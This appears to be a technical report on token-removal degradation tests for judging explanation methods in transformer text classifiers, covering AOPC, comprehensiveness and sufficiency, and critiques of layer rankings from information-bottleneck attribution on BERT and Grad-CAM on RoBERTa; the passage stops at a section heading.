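# Token-removal degradation tests for ranking layers and tokens in transformer classifiers

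## How a token-removal degradation test works

A token-removal degradation test checks explanations of a text classifier's output. A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and assigns a probability to each class. An explanation method gives every token (a word or a piece of one) an attribution score, a number for how much the token contributed to the prediction. The test removes tokens in order of these scores and tracks the probability of the classifier's original answer. If the top-scoring tokens contributed most to the prediction, that probability should drop early.

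Computer vision researchers developed the idea on images around 2015 to compare explanation methods, and applied it to text within a year. Later work used the test to rank the layers of a transformer (the neural network design behind most current language models) and to argue about which tokens matter most, including hidden marker tokens that the software adds.

### Inside a transformer classifier

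These experiments usually use BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), or its close relative RoBERTa. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries for BERT. It also inserts special tokens, with [CLS] at the start of the input and [SEP] after each text segment, so a task that compares two sentences has a second [SEP]. The phrase "a dull but moving film" enters the model as seven tokens, five of them words.

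Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors that represent the token, its position and its segment. Twelve layers transform the vectors in turn. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per position, and each output vector is called a hidden state.

A layer has two parts, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Self-attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors too. To update the position of "film", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The output for "film" is the sum of all the value vectors, each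 multiplied by its weight. For all positions at once:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The smaller BERT does this twelve times in parallel in every layer, with different learned weights each time. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After each of these two steps, the layer adds the step's input to its output and normalises the sum.

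In BERT, every position can attend to every other, including [CLS] and [SEP]. After one layer, the hidden state at "film" can already contain information from "dull" and "moving", and eleven more layers of mixing follow. Scoring tokens by their hidden states at a late layer therefore assumes that each hidden state is still linked to the token at its position.

The classification head is the small final piece that turns all this into an answer. It takes the last hidden state at [CLS], which Devlin and colleagues write as $C$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class, and applies a softmax, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to one:

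$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

The classification head uses only the final state at the [CLS] position, so "moving" can affect the prediction only through attention that carries its information there. The softmax produces a full set of probabilities for any input, however strange, so the model cannot abstain.

### The procedure

For one text, the test runs like this:

1. Run the classifier on the full text. Note the class with the highest probability, and the probability.
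2. Give every removable token an attribution score for that class.
3. Sort the tokens by score.
4. Remove the top $k$ tokens.
5. Run the same classifier on what is left and record the probability of the original class, even if another class now leads.
6. Raise $k$ and repeat, until a chosen share of the tokens has gone.

Averaging the recorded probabilities over many texts, at each share of tokens removed, gives the degradation curve.

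Removing a token can mean deleting it, replacing it with [MASK] or blocking attention to it, and this choice can change the curve. Some tokens are protected from removal. [CLS] is the obvious candidate, since the head needs a state at that position, and many tests also protect [SEP]. Most tests compute the scores once, on the full text, and do not update them as tokens are removed, which matters when the wording is redundant. If a review contains two enthusiastic words and either is enough for a positive prediction, removing one changes little, so a method that scores words by removing them one at a time will give both a low score, even though removing both could change the prediction.

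The model stays fixed during the test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, contrast this with ROAR, which retrains a model for every share of removed features. Retraining shows how much useful information the remaining features hold for a newly trained model. Keeping the model fixed tests the model that made the prediction, which is what an explanation is supposed to be about. However, this model must then classify out-of-distribution inputs, texts unlike those in its training data. BERT's original training did involve gaps, since Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens for the model to predict and replaced most of those with [MASK]. But [MASK] does not appear in the later training on labelled examples, where the classifier learns its task from whole texts. A fall in probability after a removal may therefore come from lost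 evidence or from the garbled input.

Tests can remove tokens from either end of the ranking. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, named removal from the top "most relevant first". If the ranking is good, the predicted class's probability then falls steeply. Removing the least important tokens first should leave the probability nearly flat for a long stretch, or even raise it, because the lowest-scoring tokens may count against the predicted class. A wide gap between the two probability curves is better evidence of a good ranking than a steep fall in one.

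The usual baseline is to remove tokens in random order. A classifier will stop predicting the original class for almost any text if enough words are removed, so a falling curve alone is weak evidence for a ranking. The curve has to fall faster than the one for random removal, which researchers commonly average over several random orders to reduce the effect of chance.

The most common summary of a curve is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Write $p(\hat{y}\mid x)$ for the original probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$, and $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ for the text without its top $k$ tokens. In what follows, AOPC is the average fall over the $K$ removal steps, averaged again over texts:

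$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x_{\setminus 1..k})\right]$$

A higher score is better when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first. The original formula by Samek and colleagues also counts step zero, before anything is removed, when the drop is zero. It therefore divides by the number of removal steps plus one. For a fixed number of steps, this shrinks all scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

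### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, a classifier gives the phrase "a dull but moving film" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". Two explanation methods rank the words differently. Order A is *moving, film, a, but, dull*, and order B is *film, a, moving, but, dull*. The test deletes words from the top of each ranking and keeps [CLS] and [SEP].

| Words removed | Text left, order A | Probability, A | Text left, order B | Probability, B |
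|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dull but moving film | 0.90 | a dull but moving film | 0.90 |
| 1 | a dull but film | 0.40 | a dull but moving | 0.88 |
| 2 | a dull but | 0.38 | dull but moving | 0.87 |
| 3 | dull but | 0.36 | dull but | 0.36 |
| 4 | dull | 0.30 | dull | 0.30 |
| 5 | (no words) | 0.50 | (no words) | 0.50 |

For order A, the drops from 0.90 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.40. They add up to 2.56, and dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.512. For order B, the drops are 0.02, 0.03, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to 1.59 and give an AOPC of 0.318. Order A scores higher, as it should, because it ranks "moving" first.

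From the third step on, though, the two columns are identical, because both orders have removed the same three words by then and the classifier's output doesn't depend on which went first. The whole difference comes from the first two steps. If the test ended after those steps, the scores would be 0.51 and 0.025, a far wider gap than the longer test gives for the same two rankings. AOPC therefore depends partly on how many steps the test runs.

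The curve also rises at the end, from 0.30 to 0.50, when "dull" is removed. This rise is expected because "dull" was evidence for "negative", so removing it helps the original class. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found many such words in real data. They removed single words from film reviews and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Erasing "revelatory" improved their network's performance on the review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose correct label is negative.

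After the fifth step, the input contains only [CLS] and [SEP], and the classifier still returns a probability. It is 0.50 in this example, but it could be different. A trained model could assign 0.85 to "positive" for an empty text, and the curve for a positive review would then end close to where it started, however good the ranking. A degradation curve ends at the probability the model assigns when given only its special tokens, which can differ between models and classes.

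### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues define two further scores, for a set $r$ of tokens offered as the explanation. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when those tokens go. Sufficiency is the fall when they are the only ones that stay:

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}=p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x\setminus r)$$

$$\mathrm{sufficiency}=p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid r)$$

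High comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency runs the other way, despite its name: a low value means that the kept tokens are enough.

In the invented example, the top word of order A has a comprehensiveness of 0.50, and the top word of order B has 0.02. With the top three words, both orders score 0.54 because those words are the same. After two removals in order B, the remaining words "dull but moving" still get 0.87, so a ranking with those three on top would have an excellent sufficiency of 0.03, even though "dull" counts against the prediction. Sufficiency rewards a set of tokens that preserves the prediction, and such a set can include tokens that contribute nothing to it or count against it.

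Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the supposed evidence makes the model more confident. Sufficiency is negative when the fragment gets a higher probability than the full text. DeYoung and colleagues found this on a set of long medical articles, where even randomly chosen tokens had a sufficiency of −0.026.

Applying these definitions to a ranked list requires choosing how many tokens count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues propose using the average length of the passages that human annotators marked as evidence. They also average over five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and call the result AOPC. This is the same idea as the formula above, with uneven steps and the zero step included in the divisor. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses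 AOPC for the fall at one cut-off, 10% or 20% of the words, averaged over texts but not over steps, which this report calls comprehensiveness. A table labelled AOPC may therefore contain either quantity.

### What the scores are supposed to measure

These tests are all meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to keep such criteria separate and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since perhaps no explanation can meet a yes-or-no standard.

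In practice, the most plausible explanations are not always the most faithful. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words of film reviews in several ways, using one BERT-based network. Attention weights agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of ranking agreement, against 0.280 for LIME, a method that perturbs a text many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention did worse than random scores on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

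LIME's lead may be slightly inflated, because LIME gets its scores by perturbing the text and watching the output, which is close to what the test then does to grade them. Methods that work from gradients (how the output responds to very small changes in the input) don't have this advantage. A large recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), only partly supports this suspicion. *DocXEval* tested 13 explanation methods on BERT, RoBERTa and two models that also process page layout. Two methods that score features by blanking them out were among the best on faithfulness measures overall, but so were raw attention weights, which involve no removal.

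DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. The test checks one consequence of a faithful ranking, that removing the top-ranked tokens should hurt the prediction. Other things can also hurt a prediction, so a ranking could score well by finding the tokens whose absence most disrupts the model.

### From pixels to words

The test began with handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, an explanation method that passes the output score backwards through a network and divides it among the pixels. Because the network also used blank areas, such as the gap on the left of a 3 that shows it isn't an 8, they couldn't check LRP by comparing the highlighted pixels with the digit's outline. Instead, they inverted pixels, black to white and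 white to black, and tracked the prediction. The probability of the true digit fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring pixels, and slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were near zero.

They also noticed that flipping the top pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. The procedure had removed evidence for one class and added evidence for another. Text has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Deleting "not" from "not good" produces a different opinion instead of just removing some support for the original one.

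Samek and colleagues extended the method to photographs and added the AOPC score. They replaced small square patches with random colours, 100 patches per image or about 16% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP scored better than two rival methods on all three. The group that devised LRP overlaps heavily with the group that devised the test, which raises the worry that the test favours LRP. Samek and colleagues argue that the test makes no use of the principle on which LRP rests. Perhaps more telling, one of the rivals, which scored pixels by gradients, did worse than random order on one collection. The classifier used for that collection had been trained on a different set of photographs, and the researchers suspected that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

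Some of the same researchers applied the test to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016). They used a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and "deleted" a word by setting its vector to zero. They measured accuracy over the whole set of documents, whereas later tests track the probability for each text. When they removed the most relevant words first from posts the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest with LRP's ranking. They also removed the least relevant words first from posts it had misclassified, and accuracy rose with LRP's ranking. Gradient scores failed in this second test because they were squared and so always positive. A low score could identify a word with little influence, but not one that pushed the network towards the wrong topic. In work published the same year, Li and colleagues erased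 single words and also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal would change a decision.

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, brought the test close to its present form by ranking words for the predicted class, so the test needs no correct labels. The paper also provides the closest thing the test has to a calibration. One of its classifiers was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each word, so the right ranking is known in advance. On film reviews, that ranking had an AOPC of 0.372 over the first ten deletions, compared with 0.369 for LIME and 0.007 for random order. On a small neural network, the prediction switched after 68% of the text was deleted in random order, and after about 6% when words were ranked by the effect of omitting them.

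That is good evidence that the test can identify a correct ranking. It is weaker evidence that the test works for transformers, because the words in a logistic regression do not interact, and removing many of them causes no special problem. Nguyen then asked crowdworkers to guess the classifier's output from highlighted words, and found that their judgements correlated only moderately with the deletion scores.

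The procedure has changed little since ERASER made it a standard benchmark. Saifullah and colleagues remove 1% of the features at a time and score a ranking by its AOPC minus the AOPC of a random-order baseline.

To rank layers, a researcher uses the hidden states or gradients at each layer of a single model to compute a separate order of the input tokens, called a layer-based ranking. The researcher then runs the removal test on each ranking and sorts the layers by their scores. The standard version still removes tokens at the input, and all twelve layers process the remaining ones. A high AOPC for layer 9 is direct evidence that the states at that layer give a good order for deleting words, but showing that layer 9 contributes more to the prediction than layer 3 requires a separate argument.

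## Ranking BERT's layers with an information bottleneck

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, ran a degradation test for each of BERT's twelve layers. They scored the tokens of film reviews from the hidden states after each layer, then removed tokens in the order of those scores. Layers 8 and 9 gave the steepest degradation curves. They concluded that these layers seem to encode the most important information for the prediction.

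Their explanation method comes from image classification, where *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as information bottleneck attribution. The method replaces as much of a layer's output with noise as it can while the network still gives the right answer, and treats whatever it cannot replace as important.

### Adding noise after one layer

The starting point is a BERT classifier already trained on its task. Call the hidden states after some layer $l$ $X$. Before they go on to the next layer, the method blends every number in them with random noise:

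$$T=\mu\odot X+(1-\mu)\odot\varepsilon$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mu$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every number in $X$. The next layer receives the original number where the mask is 1 and only noise where it is 0. The noise $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with the same mean and variance as $X$, so the numbers reaching the next layer keep roughly their usual size.

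BERT's own weights stay fixed. The method fits a new mask for every text, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\beta\cdot\mathbb{E}_X\left[D_{KL}\big(P(T\mid X)\,\|\,Q(T)\big)\right]$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target label when it works from the noisy states. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the distribution of the blended states for a given text, $P(T\mid X)$, is from that of pure noise, $Q(T)$, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A mask of ones would keep the cross-entropy low but make the KL divergence large, while a mask of zeros would reduce the divergence to zero but leave the classifier with no evidence. $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two terms, and a larger $\beta$ means more noise.

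Jiang and colleagues start every mask value at about 0.993, so the mask lets almost everything through at first, and then take ten optimisation steps. At each step they run ten copies of the text with different noise to stabilise the result. Scoring one text therefore takes about a hundred passes through the model.

### Why the KL term limits the information

What the method would ideally penalise is the mutual information $I(X;T)$, which is how much $T$ reveals about $X$. Computing it requires the distribution of $T$ over all possible texts, $P(T)$, and there is no formula for that. Schulz and colleagues use $Q(T)$ in its place, which treats every entry as independent and normally distributed. They derive the exact relation between the two quantities:

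$$I(X;T)=\mathbb{E}_X\left[D_{KL}\big(P(T\mid X)\,\|\,Q(T)\big)\right]-D_{KL}\big(P(T)\,\|\,Q(T)\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only make the result larger. The penalty may overestimate the information that gets through, on average over inputs, but it cannot underestimate it. (Jiang and colleagues print the last term with its two distributions swapped, which makes no difference to the bound.)

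The KL term is most useful when it is zero. A zero at some position means that the next layer received only noise there, so if the classifier still reached the right answer, it did not need the information from that position. Schulz and colleagues point out that the network might still use this information without added noise.

In text, a score of zero after layer 9 applies to the hidden state at a position, and by then other positions may hold what the original word contributed. In "a dull but moving film", attention could have carried the evidence from "moving" to [CLS] by layer 6. The position of "moving" could then score near zero after layer 9, even if the word decided the answer.

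Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) raise this objection more generally in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. They argue that scores from a hidden layer only approximate the importance of the input, and that mapping them back to it is reasonable only for convolutional networks, which keep each part of an image in its place. They also tried the method on film reviews with an LSTM, which reads text word by word, and judged that the method failed to identify the relevant input words. An LSTM is not a transformer, but both mix information between positions.

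### From the mask to a score per token

After the ten steps, the method computes the KL divergence for each number in $X$ and adds up the 768 values at each position to get that token's attribution score.

Both distributions are normal, so each value has a simple formula. Let $z$ be the distance of the original number from the noise mean, measured in standard deviations. Then, for one entry with mask value $\mu$:

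$$D_{KL}=-\ln(1-\mu)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\mu)^2+\mu^2z^2-1\right]$$

With $\mu=0$, this is zero for any $z$. With $\mu=0.5$, it is 0.32 for a number at the mean and 0.82 for a number two standard deviations away. The score therefore depends on how unusual a hidden state is as well as on how much of it the mask lets through. If $\beta$ is very small, the mask hardly moves from its starting value, so tokens differ only in how unusual their hidden states are. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that at $\beta$ of $10^{-6}$ or less, the degradation curve looked much like the one from using $X$ itself as the scores.

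### The test on four datasets

Jiang and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE). MNLI has a "matched" version, which uses the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" version, which uses new ones. The researchers put the bottleneck after layer 9, except for RTE, where they put it after layer 10 and made $\beta$ ten times larger.

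They compared it with LIME, random scores, and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. The table shows how much the target label's probability falls after the top 11% of tokens are removed. This is comprehensiveness at a single cut-off, except that it uses the probability of the target label, which may differ from the model's prediction.

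| Dataset | Information bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI matched | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

On IMDB the bottleneck's drop is about two and a half times that of integrated gradients, and its lead on MNLI is also large. On AG News its drop is smaller than those of both other methods, so the abstract's claim of better results on four datasets does not hold at this cut-off. The AG News drops are tiny for every method, perhaps because a news item contains many words that indicate its topic. RTE is weak evidence either way, because the bottleneck leads by 0.016 and the standard error of a mean probability over only 277 examples can be as high as 0.03.

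The competing methods also ran with limited computation. GPU memory limited LIME to 100 perturbed copies of each text, from which it had to estimate a weight for every word in reviews that can be hundreds of words long. Integrated gradients used ten steps. Both might have done better with more computation, though on IMDB they were far behind.

Jiang and colleagues removed tokens only from the top of the ranking, so their test lacks a safeguard used in the image version. Schulz and colleagues removed image tiles from both ends of the ranking and measured the area between the two curves, to avoid rewarding a method merely for finding whatever disrupts the network fastest.

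### What the normalised curves hide

For their plots, Jiang and colleagues average the probability over all texts at each step and rescale it:

$$d=\frac{\bar{p}-m}{o-m}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average probability at that step, $o$ is the probability for the full texts, and $m$ is the lowest probability any method reaches at the end of the removal. The paper calls $d$ the normalised probability drop, but it falls from 1 to 0, so it measures the share of the drop that remains.

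The rescaling hides the size of the drop. Suppose that removing everything takes one classifier from 0.95 to 0.90 and another from 0.95 to 0.05. Both rescaled curves run from 1 to 0, but at 0.5 the first classifier has lost 0.025 and the second 0.45. A dataset like AG News, where the top 11% of tokens hardly matter, can therefore produce a curve as steep as the one for IMDB.

It also doesn't show where the curve ends. $d$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the invented example of "a dull but moving film", where the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.30 and then rose to 0.50, the lowest value of $d$ would be −0.5.

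The comparison of layers still holds, because those curves all come from one model and one set of texts. The rescaling is therefore the same for each curve and doesn't change their order.

### The layer sweep

To compare layers, Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 random reviews from the IMDB test set and repeated the procedure with the bottleneck after each layer in turn. Layers 8 and 9 gave the steepest curves, followed by layer 1. Among the other layers, inserting the bottleneck later generally led to a smaller drop. They published these results as plots, without a score for each layer.

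They explain the two peaks differently. After layer 1 the tokens are still distinct, so the scores probably capture the sentiment of individual words. For layers 8 and 9, they cite work on early exit, which found that stopping BERT after one of these layers gives results not much worse than running it to the end, and they infer that these layers encode a lot of information.

They also show two examples. In a positive film review, "liked" and "intrigued" have the highest scores at most layers, particularly layer 9. In an MNLI pair labelled as a contradiction, "never" stands out from layer 7 onwards. These words are sensible choices, but that is evidence only that the scores are plausible.

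### A ranking of token orders

The trouble with this reading is that the test never does anything to a layer. Jiang and colleagues take the bottleneck out again before the degradation test. They remove tokens from the input and run the complete original model on the rest, with all twelve layers in place. Write $\pi_l(x)$ for the order of the tokens in text $x$ according to layer $l$. The height of the curve for layer $l$ after $k$ removals, averaged over $N$ texts, is

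$$C_l(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p\big(y_n\mid x_n\setminus\mathrm{top}_k(\pi_l(x_n))\big)$$

The layer appears in this formula only through $\pi_l$. If layers 3 and 9 put the tokens in the same order, they get the same curve, whatever else they do in the network. A list of sentiment words that produced that order would also get the same curve, even though the list isn't part of BERT, so the curve alone can't show that a layer is important to the model.

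The sweep therefore ranks twelve layer-based rankings, not the layers themselves. It can still help anyone using the bottleneck as an explanation method choose which layer to insert it in.

Layer 9 cannot even hold more information than layer 5 in the sense of information theory, which is where the method gets its name. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, and processing cannot add information about the label $Y$ that was not already there. With $X_l$ for the hidden states after layer $l$,

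$$I(Y;X_9)\le I(Y;X_5)$$

With depth, the information can become easier for a simple classifier to use, and it can move to different token positions. The degradation test is sensitive to position because a layer scores better when its evidence is still at the positions of the words that supplied it.

Layer 12 is the extreme case because the classification head uses only [CLS], so the other states after layer 12 have no effect on the answer. With a bottleneck there, keeping a word doesn't lower the cross-entropy. The KL term pushes down the mask for every word, and the resulting ranking mostly reflects how unusual each hidden state is. A poor curve for layer 12 is therefore expected from the architecture and doesn't mean that the layer is unimportant, since it produces the [CLS] state that the head uses.

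### Whether [CLS] and [SEP] could go

Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether their test could remove [CLS] and [SEP]. They remove tokens until all are gone, but "all" may or may not include these special tokens. The instructions for their released code do not clarify this either.

Whether the test could remove [CLS] matters most for the late layers, where [CLS] is likely to have a high score. If it could, a late layer's ranking might make the probability collapse at an early step just because the classification head depends on the [CLS] position. If [CLS] was protected, the test skipped the position with the most evidence and removed words whose scores meant little. The smaller drops for later layers are consistent with [CLS] being protected, but they don't prove it.

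The same researchers, Jiang, Tang and colleagues, applied the method to the larger, 24-layer BERT in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages* (2021). The model was trained to judge whether a passage answers a search query. This time they stated explicitly that they excluded special tokens from removal. The bottleneck again did well on 6,980 queries. Removing its top 11% of tokens caused a drop of 0.565, compared with 0.265 for integrated gradients, 0.135 for random order and 0.043 for LIME.

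This time layer 16 gave the steepest curve and layer 24 a slow one. Jiang and colleagues attribute layer 24's result to the test's rule against removing [CLS], which has the highest score at that layer. Layer 24's curve is therefore flat for a reason unrelated to how much the layer matters.

They still call layer 16 the most informative layer, and note that it is two thirds of the way up, like layer 8 in the smaller model. But they also found that the share of the total score at [CLS] rises from layer 16 to layer 24. These results suggest another explanation for the peak. The hidden states of the words may increasingly reflect what matters for the task up to about layer 16, after which the evidence moves to [CLS], where the test cannot measure it. The peak would then mark the last layer at which scoring words by their positions works well. Nobody has tested this directly, but it accounts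 for both the steep curve at layer 16 and the slow one at layer 24.

### Settings that could change the order

Even as a ranking of token orders, the IMDB sweep depends on choices that may not suit all layers equally.

$\beta$ is the most worrying of these. Jiang and colleagues list one value for IMDB, $10^{-5}$, and no separate values for the layers in the sweep. All of BERT's layers have outputs of the same size, which supports using a single value. But their own rule of thumb sets $\beta$ at about ten times the ratio of the cross-entropy to the information term, and that ratio can differ between layers. Their value is also only ten times the one at which the bottleneck stopped making much difference.

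Zhang and colleagues also found that, in an image network, the KL term overestimates the information more in earlier layers, so the same procedure adds too much noise there. If BERT behaves similarly, using a single $\beta$ puts the early layers at a disadvantage, and layer 1 ranked third despite it.

More direct evidence comes from CLIP, which scores how well an image and a caption match. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, adapted the bottleneck to CLIP under the name M2IB and tried several settings at three layers. They retrained the model on captions without their top-ranked tokens and measured how much this hurt performance, where a higher score is better. With $\beta=0.1$ and a noise variance of 1, layer 9 scored 18.16 and layer 7 scored 13.31. With $\beta=0.01$ and the same noise,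 layer 7 led by 12.96 to 11.72. These are averages of three runs, so the smaller gap could be chance, but changing $\beta$ alone eliminated layer 9's lead of almost five points.

Ten optimisation steps may also be too few for some layers. The mask value is the sigmoid of a parameter that starts at 5. Schulz and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 1, which moves a parameter by roughly one unit per step. If Jiang and colleagues did the same, ten steps in the same direction would lower the parameter to about −5 and the mask from 0.993 to 0.007, which is just enough to shut out an entry. Wang and colleagues saw no significant difference with more steps on CLIP, but they did not report the comparison layer by layer.

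Chance could also affect the layer ranking. The method draws random noise, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that its heatmaps vary slightly between runs. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much their results vary across runs or reviews. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of an average probability can be up to 0.016. Comparing layers on the same reviews should reduce the uncertainty about their differences, but without published numbers we can't tell whether layers 8 and 9 are clearly ahead of layer 1 or only slightly.

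The sweep also covers only one trained model and one dataset. Jiang and colleagues chose layer 10 for RTE, which suggests that the best layer varies by task, but they do not explain the choice. A different kind of removal test gives different best layers for RoBERTa.

Finally, the sweep used IMDB test reviews, and the main IMDB result, 0.229, comes from the same test set with the bottleneck after layer 9. If the sweep guided that choice, the figure makes the bottleneck look somewhat better than it is, because its layer was chosen as the best of twelve, while the other methods had no comparable setting to tune. This can't explain the whole result, because the bottleneck also outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on MNLI, where choosing the layer by its IMDB results should give no special advantage.

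### Layer 9 as a default

Later researchers applied the method mainly to models of images and text, and kept using layer 9. Wang and colleagues did test this choice, comparing layers 7, 8 and 9 on samples that did not overlap with their test set, which avoids the selection problem. Layer 9 scored highest for images and texts from the web and for chest X-ray images, though for the X-ray images it beat layer 8 by only 37.17 to 36.99. Layer 7 scored highest for the X-ray reports. They tried no layer above 9, so they could not tell whether a later one would have done better.

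The two papers also use "layer 9" for different layers. Wang and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 9 should be the tenth. The code by Jiang and colleagues also counts from 0, but the layer their paper calls 9 has index 8 in the code, so it is the ninth.

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random noise with a calculation that gives the same scores every time and needs no $\beta$. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, describes the noise and the sensitivity to $\beta$ as the two weaknesses of M2IB that this version removes. The user must still choose a layer. Zhu and colleagues use the ninth because, they argue, middle layers combine detail with abstraction, and they compared it with layers 3 and 6 on three datasets.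 They measured how much confidence the model lost when only the high-scoring parts of the input remained, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Input scored | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Text | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Conceptual Captions | Image | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | Text | 2.37 | 2.42 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Image | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Flickr8k | Text | 1.51 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
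| Flickr8k | Image | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.45 |

Layer 9 ranks first by a wide margin for text on all three datasets, but last for images on all three. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that layer 9 is generally the best choice. *TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) adapts M2IB to images with mismatched captions and also applies the mask at a single intermediate layer.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that scores from a single layer miss evidence spread over several. They apply the bottleneck from layer 4 to layer 12 of a twelve-layer image transformer, rather than at one layer.

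Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, objects to inserting bottlenecks into finished models because the noise puts a model in conditions it was not trained for, so the explanation may not be faithful. Murphy instead trains image transformers with the bottlenecks in place. A result from Schulz and colleagues partly supports this concern. With fitted masks, an image network's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4%, because the masks are fitted to the correct label and can block evidence against it. On many images, then, the scores reflect how a modified network reached the correct answer, although the original network had misclassified the image.

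## Ranking RoBERTa's layers by hiding and revealing tokens

In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) ranked layers by scoring hidden states with gradients, mapping the scores back to the input words, and testing the resulting token orders on the twelve-layer version of RoBERTa. The scoring takes one backward pass per text, whereas the information bottleneck has to add noise to a finished model and fit a new mask for every text. The best orders came from layers 5 to 8 on sentences from film reviews (SST-2), and from layers 6, 8 and 9 on news topics (AG News). They concluded that information in the later layers matters more for classification.

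### Grad-CAM scores at a chosen layer

The scores come from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a classification. Write $h_{l,j}^{k}$ for the $k$-th number in the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$, and $y^c$ for the score of the predicted class $c$ before the softmax. The position then gets the score

$$a_{l,j}=\sum_{k=1}^{768}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{l,j}^{k}}\,h_{l,j}^{k}$$

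The gradient is the rate at which the class score rises as one number in the hidden state grows. Multiplying the gradient by that number estimates how much the number contributes to the class score. The estimate would be exact if everything after layer $l$ were linear. The contributions are added up at each position, without being mapped back to words. A ReLU then sets negative totals to zero, so positions that count against the prediction get the same score as positions that don't matter.

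The original Grad-CAM averages each feature's gradient over all positions, whereas Hou and Castanon use each position's own gradient. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers have adapted the method, also distinguishes classical Grad-CAM from versions that skip the averaging. The difference matters most at layer 12. RoBERTa's standard classification head, like BERT's, uses only the opening marker (RoBERTa's counterpart of [CLS]), so every other position at that layer has a gradient of exactly zero and, without averaging, a score of zero.

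### Mapping the scores back to words

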